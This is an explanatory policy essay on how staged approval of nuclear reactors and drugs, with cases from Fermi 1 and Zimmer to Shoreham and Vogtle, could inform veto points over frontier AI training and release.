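# Staged licensing of reactors and drugs as a template for veto points in AI development

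## What staged approval is and why regulators split it

Under staged approval, a firm needs separate permissions for successive steps of one project, and the regulator judges each step on the evidence available by then. Nuclear power and medicine are the best-known American cases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally required a company to get a construction permit before building a reactor, and then an operating license before loading fuel and starting it up. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a drug maker to file an investigational new drug application (IND) before testing a new compound on people, and later to get marketing approval before selling it.

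Both regimes now serve as models for proposals to regulate artificial intelligence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) quotes the scientist Gary Marcus, who in 2023 urged Congress to create "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI". It also lists later proposals to require licenses for training models, releasing them, or running large data centers. These proposals usually target frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

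### Vetoes and weaker duties

A veto point is a decision that cannot go ahead if a named reviewer refuses. Approval regulation is one way to use a veto point. Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, a regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking some further step, then permits or refuses that step based on the results.

Many rules require testing or let officials refuse permission, but don't do both. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but it gave officials no power to refuse a release because of those results. A duty to test or disclose may embarrass a company, inform its customers or supply evidence for a lawsuit, but the company can still go ahead. Officials can withhold an ordinary business license, but nobody has to run an experiment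 to get one.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and veto power strengthen each other. A regulator that must base its decision on test results has both a reason and the leverage to set rules for how firms run the tests. Firms also test more, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence before launch than they do. A company with more products on the way also wants a good reputation with the agency. Most of the cost of such a regime therefore comes from the experiments before the decision.

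The FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that the maker will carry out further studies, so the maker can sell the drug before finishing them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of such commitments for drugs approved in 2008, which found that makers had fulfilled 26 of 85 (31%) five years later. The figure does not isolate the effect of the veto, since some studies take longer than five years and the FDA can still pull a drug from the market. But it does suggest that making the next step depend on a test works better than accepting a promise to test later.

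### Three reasons to split an approval

A regulator has three main reasons to split its questions across stages rather than ask them all at once, either before work starts or just before the product reaches the public.

**Information arrives over time.** In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a fairly new type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, about 35 miles from Detroit. Much of the technical information did not exist yet. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a provisional construction permit after finding reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run there without undue risk. It put off the definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the plant. Three labor unions objected, and an appeals court held that the Commission had to make that finding before construction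 too. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The majority held that Congress had plainly intended a step-by-step procedure and that the Commission could accept less certainty at the earlier step.

Current law still follows this principle. Under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces, a construction permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant requests that approval and the permit includes it. Drug development is also split into stages, for a simpler reason. Until somebody takes the drug, the only safety data come from laboratories and animals.

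**Nuclear risk begins later than construction risk.** An unfueled reactor has only the dangers of a building site. The NRC's *Micro-Reactor Licensing and Deployment Considerations* (2024) traces the agency's traditional view that operation starts with fuel loading, because loading and initial testing introduce a nuclear risk. The choice of fuel loading as the dividing line is partly a convention. In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission proposed letting builders load fresh fuel under a construction permit, describing the hazard as "minimal". It dropped the idea a year later because it would save little time and might complicate licensing.

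Some companies now want to fuel very small reactors in a factory and ship them with locks, welds or neutron absorbers that make a chain reaction impossible. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025), the commissioners agreed that operation of these reactors begins when someone removes those features. Permission is therefore needed at a different step than for other reactors, but still just before the danger begins.

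For drugs, the corresponding moment is the first human dose. In a British trial in 2006, all six volunteers who received the antibody TGN1412 went into intensive care, though the dose was 500 times smaller than one that had appeared safe in animals.

**Regulators find it harder to refuse a project after money has been spent on it.** Justice William Douglas made this argument in his dissent in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*, the Detroit reactor case. He objected to leaving the safety finding until after construction because, once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The majority answered that a court could not assume the Commission would later exceed its powers. The Commission had also told the company from the start that the permit was provisional.

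Douglas was attacking the way the Commission had split its decision, so his dissent supports asking hard questions at the early stage rather than having two stages in general. That is in tension with the case for waiting for more evidence, because an early refusal wastes less money but is less well informed than a late one. Two stages let a regulator refuse some applications early and others late, provided that the early review examines something that could justify refusal.

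### Three forms of review

Veto points also differ in what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

In a default-permit review, the applicant may proceed once a deadline passes unless the reviewer objects. The IND is the standard example. After filing, the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the trial) must wait 30 days, according to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the IND then takes effect unless the agency has imposed a clinical hold, an order blocking or stopping a human trial.

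A short deadline is workable only if an objection takes effect immediately. When the FDA was writing its rules on holds, one commenter wanted most holds delayed until the sponsor had exhausted every appeal. The agency replied in *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* that it had designed the procedure for reviewers who have little time to decide. A default-permit review can still be burdensome. Karim Mikhail, acting director of the FDA's center for biologics, complains in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that sponsors who fear a hold routinely submit more data than the agency needs, which causes delay.

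Affirmative approval reverses the default, so nothing may proceed until the reviewer says yes. Marketing approval works this way because federal law bars a company from shipping a drug across state lines without an approved marketing application. The IND is technically an exemption from that ban that allows trials to take place. If the FDA is slow, the drug stays off the market. An understaffed reviewer therefore delays applications under an affirmative rule but lets them through under a default-permit rule.

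In a conformance check, the reviewer asks only whether the applicant has met criteria agreed in advance. Since 1989 the NRC has offered a combined license, which covers building a reactor and, once the plant has passed the agreed checks, operating it. Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022) reports 398 such checks for Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. On August 3, 2022, the agency's staff found that the unit met all the criteria. This finding allowed the unit to operate, according to the NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022).

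The builder benefits by not having to reargue settled questions. At this point, members of the public can get a hearing only by showing that the plant has not met or will not meet the criteria, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The weakness is that most of the judgment goes into writing those criteria, years before the plant is finished, so the check doesn't cover faults that nobody thought to include. The NRC has to rely on its continuing oversight of the plant to find them.

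### The life of a frontier model

A modern AI model is a very large network of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the network performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The table lists the usual stages in a model's life and what the developer can take back at each.

| Stage | What the developer does | What the developer can undo |
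|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses the model's size, data and computing budget | Nearly everything, apart from signed contracts |
| Pretraining | Trains the network on vast amounts of text and other data, often for months | Can stop the run and delete the weights, but cannot recover the money |
| Post-training | Trains it further on examples, ratings and scored tasks, so that it follows instructions, uses tools and refuses some requests | Can go back to an earlier saved copy |
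| Testing | Measures what the model can do and looks for dangerous abilities and behavior | Has little to undo if the tests stay cut off from outside systems |
| Internal deployment | Uses the model in its own work, before or without releasing it | Can cut off access; code and research the model produced may already be in use |
| Limited release | Gives access to selected customers or testers | Can withdraw access, but not the answers users already have |
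| General release | Opens the model to the public as an online service, or publishes the weights | Can shut down a service; cannot recall published weights |
| Updates | Changes the weights, instructions, tools or safeguards | Can restore the old version if it kept a copy |

The order is only approximate. Developers test partly trained models, and staff may start using a model before testing ends.

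Publishing a model's weights and having them stolen are irreversible in a stronger sense than the other events. Once weights are published, copies spread beyond anyone's control, and theft can happen at any time after pretraining has produced something worth stealing. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with medicine, where there is little risk that someone will seize a drug that failed in development and put it to another use. An unreleased model, however, can do harm if it is stolen. They therefore ask whether a developer should need approval for a large training run, for some later modifications, or for operating the data center that holds the weights. A veto at general release would come too late for any of these.

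Further training or changes to the surrounding software can alter what a model does, which makes it hard to say when an approved model has become a new one. Drug and reactor regulators handle this problem with change control rules, which sort changes to an approved product by whether they need new approval, notice or only a record. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI yet meets the conditions that drug approval relies on. The first condition they list is a stable, identifiable product.

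### Who could hold a veto over AI

Either a government regulator or a committee of the developer's board of directors could hold a veto over these steps. A regulator's refusal legally binds every company in its jurisdiction, and a company that disagrees can go to court. A board committee gets its power from the company's own rules, so its refusal binds only that company, and whoever controls the board can usually change the rules or replace the members. But a committee can see plans and test results long before an outsider would, and a company can set one up without waiting for legislation.

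Either body can use any of the three forms of review. In a default-permit review, a launch goes ahead unless the committee objects. With affirmative approval, the launch can't go ahead until the committee signs off. In a conformance check, the committee may only confirm that the model passed tests chosen in advance.

A committee that can only advise has no veto, however expert its members. In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission issued a construction permit for the Detroit reactor even though the Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had written a report that the U.S. Supreme Court later called "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe in operation.

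## How a reactor is approved, step by step, and what each step catches

Under Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a reactor needs a construction permit and then an operating license. Every commercial power reactor now running in the United States was licensed this way, except the two newest units at Vogtle. Some of the worst faults were found between the two steps or after both.

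### Permission to build

According to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, an applicant for a construction permit files a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental review, financial information and an assessment of the need for the plant. The safety analysis covers the site's geology, earthquakes, water, weather and nearby population. It also includes the design criteria and the plant's predicted response to hypothetical accidents.

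The NRC's staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. They then compare the design with the agency's rules and publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation report. Separately, they draft an environmental impact statement, invite comments from the public and other agencies, and publish a final version. Staff seldom have to recommend refusal, because the applicant responds to their questions by supplying more analysis, changing the design or giving up.

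The application and the staff's evaluation also go to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of technical experts that Congress wrote into the Atomic Energy Act. The committee questions the applicant and the staff in public meetings, then reports to the five commissioners who head the agency. It cannot veto an application, just as it could not in the Detroit case of 1956.

A public hearing comes next, and the Atomic Energy Act makes it mandatory even if nobody objects to the plant. Traditionally, an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board of one lawyer and two technical experts ran the hearing. In recent years the commissioners have held uncontested hearings themselves. Members of the public can make statements or petition to join as full parties and contest the application.

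To grant the permit, the agency must make the findings in section 50.35 of its rules, which allow for an unfinished design:

- The applicant has described the main features of the design and the criteria behind them.
- Any missing technical information can reasonably wait, and the applicant will supply it in the final safety report.
- If a safety feature still needs research, the applicant has a program for doing it.
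- There is reasonable assurance that this research will settle the open safety questions before the scheduled end of construction, and that the plant can run at this site without undue risk to the public.

The commissioners can refuse the permit, and so can a licensing board in a contested case. A permit leaves the detailed design, the operating procedures and most emergency planning for later, but it can't defer the choice of site in the same way because nobody can move a finished plant.

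Site review has stopped at least one bad project. In the early 1960s Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) wanted to build a reactor at Bodega Head, north of San Francisco and very close to the San Andreas Fault. After PG&E dug the pit for the reactor, geologists found a fault running through it. In October 1964 the ACRS advised that engineers could make the plant safe, but the Atomic Energy Commission's staff called the site unsuitable, and PG&E withdrew within days.

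A site review can only account for the geology known at the time. PG&E got a permit in 1968 for the first unit at Diablo Canyon, farther down the California coast. Three years later, two geologists working for Shell Oil published evidence of a large fault a few miles offshore, now called the Hosgri Fault. PG&E had to reanalyze and strengthen a plant that was already well under construction.

An applicant can start some work before it has a construction permit, under a limited work authorization. The rules put this work entirely at the applicant's risk. They also bar the agency from counting money already spent on the work when it decides on the permit, a provision that the commissioners kept in NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). This partly addresses Justice Douglas's worry about momentum, though officials may find it hard to ignore a half-built site.

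### Inspection during construction

Before issuing the permit, the NRC also evaluates the applicant's quality assurance program for design and construction, meaning the procedures, checks and records meant to show that the builders followed the approved design. Appendix B to Part 50 lists 18 criteria for the program, covering subjects such as design control, purchasing, welding, inspection and record keeping. Reviewers can only judge the program on paper at this stage, so inspectors have to check later whether the company follows it.

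This stage has no scheduled approval, so work continues unless the NRC intervenes. It can cite violations, impose fines or suspend the permit.

**Zimmer.** Cincinnati Gas and Electric got its construction permit for the William H. Zimmer plant in Moscow, Ohio, in 1972. In 1980 a private investigator the company had hired took complaints about bad welding and other faults to the NRC, whose staff looked into them and found little. The agency opened a much larger investigation in early 1981, after a whistleblowers' group took up the case. That November, investigators reported 40 violations, based on nearly 1,000 examples and involving 12 of the 18 quality criteria. The NRC proposed a $200,000 fine, half for failing to document and carry out an adequate quality program and half for false records and harassing quality inspectors.

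NRC managers and inspectors who assessed the utility's performance from October 1980 to March 1982 described "a major breakdown" in its quality assurance. Time's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant* put the eventual number of violations at about 15,000 and blamed the utility's attempt to save money on quality control. On November 12, 1982, the commissioners issued the NRC's *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* (1982), which suspended safety-related construction with immediate effect.

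The agency then split the restart into stages too. In a later letter, the NRC's staff approved the utility's basic plan for reorganizing its management but withheld approval of its plans for checking the existing work and continuing construction. The engineering company Bechtel meanwhile estimated that the finished plant would cost $3.1 billion, up from an earlier $1.7 billion, according to *Zimmer cancellation looms; CG and E mulls its options*. Bechtel also expected completion to take another two to three years.

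The owners gave up on nuclear power at Zimmer in January 1984 and later turned the plant into a coal-fired one. The Texas Observer (1987) reported that the reactor was 97 percent complete when they abandoned it "because safety could not be assured". That figure measured how much the builders had installed, but much of the remaining work was proving that those parts were sound and replacing them if they weren't. The utility could not prove this even where the work was good, because some records were false and others were missing.

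Consumers Power Company got permits in December 1972 for two reactors at Midland, Michigan. In 1978 the building for the plant's emergency diesel generators turned out to be sinking faster than its designers had predicted. These generators power the reactors' cooling if the plant loses outside power. The builders had not properly compacted the soil under this building and other safety-related structures.

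In December 1979 the NRC's staff ordered Consumers Power to stop the related soil work until it had won approval for its repairs. The staff also alleged that the company had misdescribed the soil in its final safety report. But the order did not take effect immediately, and Consumers Power blocked it by requesting a hearing, so work continued. In April 1982 the licensing board required the company to get the staff's approval before doing more soil work. Consumers Power abandoned the plant in July 1984, when it was about 85 percent complete and had cost roughly $4 billion.

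The Zimmer order took effect immediately, while the staff order at Midland had little direct effect for more than two years. A power to stop work is much weaker if the company can keep working during an appeal.

At both sites the fault had existed for years before the NRC acted on it. Altman, Ankrum and Brach studied such failures for Congress in *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*. According to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*, they traced the major problems to managers at some utilities who did not or could not run their projects effectively. If they were right, a better review of the preliminary design would have done little for Zimmer or Midland, but a closer check of whether the company could manage the job might have helped.

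### Permission to operate

During construction, the utility applies for an operating license and files a final safety analysis report. The report describes the finished design, the plant's operating limits, its expected response to accidents and its emergency plans. The utility also updates its environmental report. It submits a separate quality program for operations, because running a plant requires different checks from building one.

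The staff write a new safety evaluation and consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) on the emergency plans. The ACRS reviews the application again. This time a hearing is not automatic, but anyone whose interests the license might affect can request one after the NRC publishes a notice.

Section 50.57 of the rules sets a higher standard than the one for a construction permit. The NRC must find that the builders have substantially completed the plant in line with the permit and the application, and that the utility is technically qualified to run it. It must also have reasonable assurance that the utility can do so without endangering the public. Because the plant only has to be substantially complete, the NRC can issue a license with conditions that require the utility to finish particular tests or repairs by a certain date or before reaching a certain power.

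The commissioners can refuse the license, and so can a licensing board if an opponent has brought a dispute before it. A board first refused one in January 1984, for Commonwealth Edison's nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois. The League of Women Voters of Rockford and other opponents had challenged the quality of the contractors' work. The board had lost confidence in the quality assurance of several contractors, above all Hatfield Electric, which installed electrical equipment.

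Commonwealth Edison was already reinspecting a sample of the old work. The NRC's staff supported the license and were willing to judge the results themselves after the hearing ended, but the licensing board would not leave so large a question to them. In May 1984 an appeal board ruled that the licensing board should take evidence on the reinspection rather than refuse the license outright. The licensing board did so, and in October it cleared the way for a license. The NRC allowed full-power operation in February 1985.

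Byron is weak evidence that operating license reviews keep dangerous plants from running, since the reinspection satisfied the same board that had refused the license. The board did catch a gap in the proof, which the staff had been prepared to close in private. It could do so because it was independent of the staff and because outsiders had forced the question into a hearing, without which no board would have reviewed it.

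### From loading fuel to full power

Permission to operate can come in stages. The NRC has often issued a license for loading fuel and testing at up to 5 percent of full power, and authorized full power later. It did this in 1995 with the first unit at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Watts Bar plant, as Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reported. To get the low-power license, the utility had to finish construction and meet the safety and environmental requirements.

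The limit works because the danger grows with power and time. A reactor that has run briefly at a few percent of its capacity has built up far less radioactive material than one that has run for months at full power. Its fuel also gives off much less heat after shutdown, so operators have longer to respond if cooling fails. The NRC's rules therefore allow testing at up to 5 percent power before FEMA and the NRC have made their findings on emergency preparedness outside the plant, but require those findings before the reactor goes higher.

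The crew tests the reactor in a fixed order. Before loading fuel, it runs the pumps, valves, instruments and backup power supplies without any nuclear reaction. After loading fuel, it checks the control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow or stop the chain reaction. It then starts a chain reaction for the first time and compares the reactor's behavior with the designers' predictions.

During the rise to full power, the crew usually pauses at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. At each level it takes measurements and deliberately causes some disturbances, such as shutting down the turbine, to check that the plant responds safely. Once the company has its full-power license, it needs no further NRC approval to move up a level. It normally decides for itself whether the results are good enough, though NRC inspectors watch and can intervene.

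The gap between the low-power license and full power gave PG&E time to find a design error at Diablo Canyon. The NRC issued the low-power license for Unit 1 in September 1981, after years of argument about the Hosgri Fault. Within days, a PG&E engineer noticed that the company had calculated earthquake loads on some of Unit 1's equipment from a drawing of Unit 2, which has a mirror-image layout. Engineers had therefore designed some supports for the wrong loads.

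The reviewers had studied the earthquake, the methods of analysis and the results in great detail, but none of that would reveal a mix-up of drawings. In November 1981 the commissioners suspended the license before PG&E had loaded any fuel, and they required an independent check of the design. The checkers found more errors, and PG&E made extensive changes. It loaded fuel in late 1983 and got its full-power license in November 1984.

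The license suspension also affected other companies. James Keppler, an NRC regional administrator, sent a utility the Diablo Canyon order and a summary of the Zimmer investigation to help it judge its own quality program. He also wrote that the agency was considering special checks at plants still under construction.

But an engineer at the company found the drawing error, not a regulator carrying out one of the official steps. The staged license only made it easier for the NRC to act on the discovery.

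### Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, passed every step. The NRC gave it an operating license in February 1978, and it entered commercial service that December. About half of its core melted on March 28, 1979.

The accident began with a routine fault in the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators. A relief valve opened, as it should have, to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but then it stuck open and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A gauge showed a high level in one tank, so the operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and the releases outside were small.

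Startup tests had exposed parts of this problem. In March 1978, a day after the reactor's first chain reaction, a power supply failed and the same valve opened and stayed open. The utility then added a light in the control room, but it showed only whether the valve had been sent an electrical signal to open. During the accident, the light went out while the valve was still open.

An even closer warning came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators made the same mistake with the emergency cooling. The plant was running at only 9 percent power, and the operators closed off the leak in about 20 minutes, so the fuel was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so before the accident in Pennsylvania.

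The dangerous mistake at Davis-Besse happened at low power, when it could do little harm, which is the purpose of running at low power first. But the lesson did not reach other plants, because a license applies to one plant and no step in another plant's approval required anyone to collect near misses from similar reactors and act on them.

President Carter's commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, also faulted the NRC for concentrating on equipment and neglecting the people who ran it. License reviewers had focused on large, sudden pipe breaks, reasoning that a plant able to survive those could survive smaller leaks. They had given much less thought to a slow leak that might confuse the operators. Afterward, the NRC tightened its rules on operator training and control rooms, used the low-power test period to give crews practice in unusual conditions, and expanded its program of placing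 resident inspectors at plants.

### How the 2026 rules change the reviewers

Congress's ADVANCE Act of 2024 and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 pushed the NRC to license reactors faster. By December 2026 the agency had changed the mandatory and contested hearings and issued a rule to narrow the work of the ACRS.

The mandatory hearing survives because the Atomic Energy Act requires it. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* that these hearings had to cover environmental issues. The Atomic Energy Commission responded with a list of environmental findings that whoever presided had to make, including whether, after weighing costs and benefits, the permit should be issued. In 2007 the NRC dropped the list from its main hearing rule but kept similar environmental findings elsewhere in its regulations. Its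 April 2026 rule, in force since May 15, removed those too.

The NRC reasons that the law requires a hearing but doesn't require it to produce any particular findings. The commissioners must still make the safety findings before issuing a permit, but they can make them separately and hold the hearing earlier so that it doesn't delay the permit. The agency says the rule neither adds nor relaxes any safety requirement. Still, the uncontested hearing is no longer much of a veto point, because commissioners can use it to ask questions in public but have to make any decision to refuse a permit separately.

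A contested hearing can still block a license, but on a tighter schedule. Under a rule the NRC completed in October 2026, a hearing starts as soon as practicable after a judge or board accepts a dispute, instead of after the staff finishes its technical review. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most cases should take about a year. Earlier cases often took several years.

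An earlier hearing works well for disputes about a site or a design, where the evidence exists from the start. It works less well for a case like Byron's, where the important evidence came from inspections near the end of construction. Unless opponents had a way to raise new evidence late, the board might rule before anybody knew how well the contractors had worked.

The ACRS rule was not yet in force in early December 2026. The NRC published it on November 17, and it takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. The committee will still review applications for construction permits and operating licenses, as the statute demands. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investment newsletter article that welcomes the change, lists what it will lose:

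- automatic review of license renewals, of which 85 are coming up
- subjects such as off-site emergency planning, physical security and routine radiation protection
- the power to begin general safety studies without the commissioners' approval

The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule and called it "reflective of our mission" (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). By April 2026 the ACRS was already concentrating on its statutory duties, so part of the change is a formality.

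The historical cases partly support the NRC. Inspectors, a licensing board and a utility's own engineer found the faults at Zimmer, Midland, Byron and Diablo Canyon, and the committee was more lenient than the staff at Bodega Head. But the new rule directs the committee toward "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, and the Three Mile Island accident resulted from a stuck valve and a misleading gauge on a reactor type already in service. A committee that can't start its own studies is also less able to connect events at different plants, a step that was missed after Davis-Besse.

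A broader proposal from July 2026 bears more directly on construction. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that it would let companies use simpler quality criteria in place of Appendix B and would end the NRC's oversight of suppliers in some cases. It would also let applicants begin building parts that don't affect safety as soon as the agency accepts an application for review. The change to the quality criteria deserves the most scrutiny, because Appendix B was the standard investigators used to establish what had gone wrong at Zimmer.

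The table matches each step to the evidence available at the time and to the faults found there.

| Step | Evidence | Fault caught or missed | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review for a construction permit | Preliminary safety report, site geology | Caught an unsuitable earthquake site | Bodega Head, 1964 |
| ACRS review | Application and technical studies | Accepted the site that the staff opposed | Bodega Head, 1964 |
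| Mandatory hearing | Staff reviews, public statements | No catch in these cases | None |
| Inspection during construction | Site visits, records, workers' accounts | Caught false records and failed quality control, but late | Zimmer, 1981–82 |
| Inspection during construction | Measurements of sinking buildings | Caught badly compacted soil, but the first order did not take effect | Midland, 1978–82 |
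| Operating license hearing | Final safety report, testimony about contractors | Caught a lack of proof that contractors' work was sound | Byron, 1984 |
| Low-power license, before fuel loading | An engineer's check of drawings | Caught earthquake loads based on the wrong unit | Diablo Canyon, 1981 |
| Rise to full power | The plant's behavior at low power | Exposed a stuck valve and a misleading gauge, but the warning did not reach other plants | Davis-Besse, 1977 |
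| Full-power operation | Instruments and operators' judgment | Missed the same combination until the core had melted | Three Mile Island, 1979 |

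## Whether to refuse before or after the money is spent

Most of the faults in these cases, though not the one at Bodega Head, came to light after the owners had committed very large sums. A regulator can avoid that by demanding proof of safety before building starts, but then it has to judge the plant from plans alone. The United States has licensed reactors both ways.

### The Detroit reactor and its accident

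In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*, the U.S. Supreme Court let the full safety finding on the Detroit reactor wait until the operating license. Both the majority and Justice Douglas cited a 1954 Senate debate. Senator Hubert Humphrey had proposed barring construction permits until the Commission had completed its licensing procedures, because he feared "considerable pressure" to license a plant once a company had built it. He withdrew the amendment when the bill's floor manager assured him that a permit and a license were equivalent. The majority thought this exchange concerned only notice and hearings, but Douglas thought it showed that Congress wanted the safety question settled before construction.

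Industry disliked late refusals too. Its witnesses told Congress in 1954 that it was unfair that a company might invest large sums in a reactor and then be unable to run it. They objected again the next year, but Congress did not change the law.

The majority pointed to several protections against money already spent influencing the licensing decision. The government and the company conceded that the Commission could not consider the investment when it decided whether to grant the operating license. The company was building at its own risk. Under the rules of the time, the reactor could reach full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

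Douglas worried about the regulator's pride as well as the company's money. "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant,'" he wrote. A rule against considering the investment doesn't remove that motive, because officials who approved construction would still look bad if the plant stood idle.

The Commission later licensed the reactor, known as Fermi 1. According to the NRC's *Fermi*, the reactor had its first chain reaction in August 1963 and ran at low power until it received a high-power license in December 1965. In October 1966, two of its fuel assemblies began to melt. Operators shut the reactor down, and there was no abnormal release of radioactive material. It restarted almost four years later and closed for good in 1972.

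*Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) traces the accident to a safety improvement. Late in construction, the builders screwed zirconium plates onto a structure under the core, which guided the flow of liquid sodium coolant. If the core melted, the plates would help spread out the molten fuel so that it could cool. Two plates broke loose and blocked about 97 percent of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies. Engineers later decided that the accident the plates guarded against could not happen, and never replaced them.

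The 1956 review could not have examined plates the builders added years later. Even the full early finding Douglas wanted would probably have missed them, unless the company had also needed approval for each later change. But the reviewers who licensed the finished reactor did not prevent the accident either.

The gradual rise in power did produce a warning. In June 1966, sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20 to 25 percent hotter than expected, and in August the difference reached 40 to 47 percent. The operators moved assemblies around the core to even out the temperatures. They then raised the power to 50 percent, the highest level yet, without knowing the cause.

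Fermi 1 can't show whether the money already spent swayed the Commission, because the Commission never had a clear reason to refuse the reactor a license. Shoreham, on Long Island in New York, is a better test.

### Shoreham, a finished plant that never opened

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) proposed the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1965. The company expected to spend $124 million and open the plant in 1973, according to the New York Appellate Division (1990). LILCO later enlarged the design, and construction ran more than a decade late. By 1986 the plant had cost almost $5 billion, and keeping it idle added about $30 million a month.

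By 1984 the plant was complete and the NRC was satisfied that LILCO had resolved all the technical safety issues (Environmental Law Reporter, 1987). The agency then divided the early testing into four phases, from loading fuel to running at 5 percent power, and authorized them in two orders. The main remaining obstacle to full power was the emergency plan.

After Three Mile Island, the federal government imposed strict emergency planning requirements. New York's governor and Suffolk County doubted that anyone could meet them at the county's Shoreham nuclear plant, and from 1983 they refused to help its owner, LILCO, prepare a plan. Long Island's geography was obvious from the start, but the requirement that made it a barrier to licensing came when the plant was well under construction.

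The refusal held up the license for years. In late 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let a utility write its own evacuation plan, on the assumption that state and local officials would cooperate in a real emergency. The commissioners voted 4 to 0 for a full-power license in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* noted that Shoreham was the first American plant licensed on the basis of a utility's own emergency plan.

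By then, New York had found another way to stop the plant. In February 1989 the governor and LILCO agreed that the company would transfer Shoreham to the Long Island Power Authority, a public body, for $1 and would not operate it in the meantime. The state would then dismantle it.

In return for giving up Shoreham, which never ran commercially, LILCO got a financial rescue. New York's highest court upheld the agreement in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo*. Judge Hancock dissented, listing guaranteed rate increases of 5 percent in 1989 and 1990, projected increases of 4.6 percent a year through 1999, and a tax deduction worth $2 billion.

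The State of New York tried to get the NRC to stop the plant and failed, so it stopped the plant itself with the owner's consent. Electricity customers and taxpayers bore much of the cost.

The NRC's behavior fits Douglas's prediction, since it changed a rule that was keeping a finished plant closed. But the NRC also had a reason that didn't depend on the money already spent, because a state that could block a license by refusing to plan for emergencies would have a veto that Congress had not given it. The new rule also helped the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, where Massachusetts had refused to plan for its side of the border. Seabrook got its full-power license in 1990 and still runs. The change might have been justified even if neither plant had been built, but it was urgent because both were finished.

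### Part 52 moves the decision forward

In 1989 the NRC adopted Part 52 of its regulations, which lets a company settle almost every question before it builds. This gave industry the protection it had sought in 1954. It also produced the early safety finding that Douglas had wanted, but took away most of the opponents' second chance to object. Lochbaum (2014) points out in *Nuclear Licensing* that opponents had needed to win at only one of the two old steps to block a company.

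Part 52 separates the approvals by subject:

| Decision | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | Most safety and environmental questions about a site, for up to 20 years | The final choice of reactor and permission to build it |
| Design certification | The safety of a standard design that many plants can use | The particular site and the company that will build there |
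| Combined license | Permission to build, and to operate once the plant meets agreed criteria | Whether the builders follow the approved design |
| Finding before fuel loading | Whether the finished plant meets every criterion | Faults that the criteria do not cover |

A company can apply for a combined license without getting an early site permit or using a certified design. If it applies for an early site permit, it can include emergency plans, which would bring out a dispute like Shoreham's before construction begins.

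The criteria are part of a package called inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each ITAAC identifies a feature of the approved design, the check the company must perform on it and the result that counts as a pass. One might require the company to run a pump and show that it delivers a stated flow. World Nuclear News' *First new Vogtle unit closing in on October fuel load* explains that most ITAAC come from the design certification and the rest from the site.

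The company does the checks and notifies the NRC as it completes them. NRC staff review every notice but inspect only a sample of the work. The company cannot load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets all the criteria.

### What happened at Vogtle

Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia were the first reactors to go through the whole process. The NRC issued their combined licenses on February 10, 2012, nearly four years after the application. Roberts reports in *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation* that Unit 3 then had 875 ITAAC. Later license changes reduced them to the 398 that the NRC found complete in August 2022. The NRC made the same finding for Unit 4 on July 28, 2023, according to its notice.

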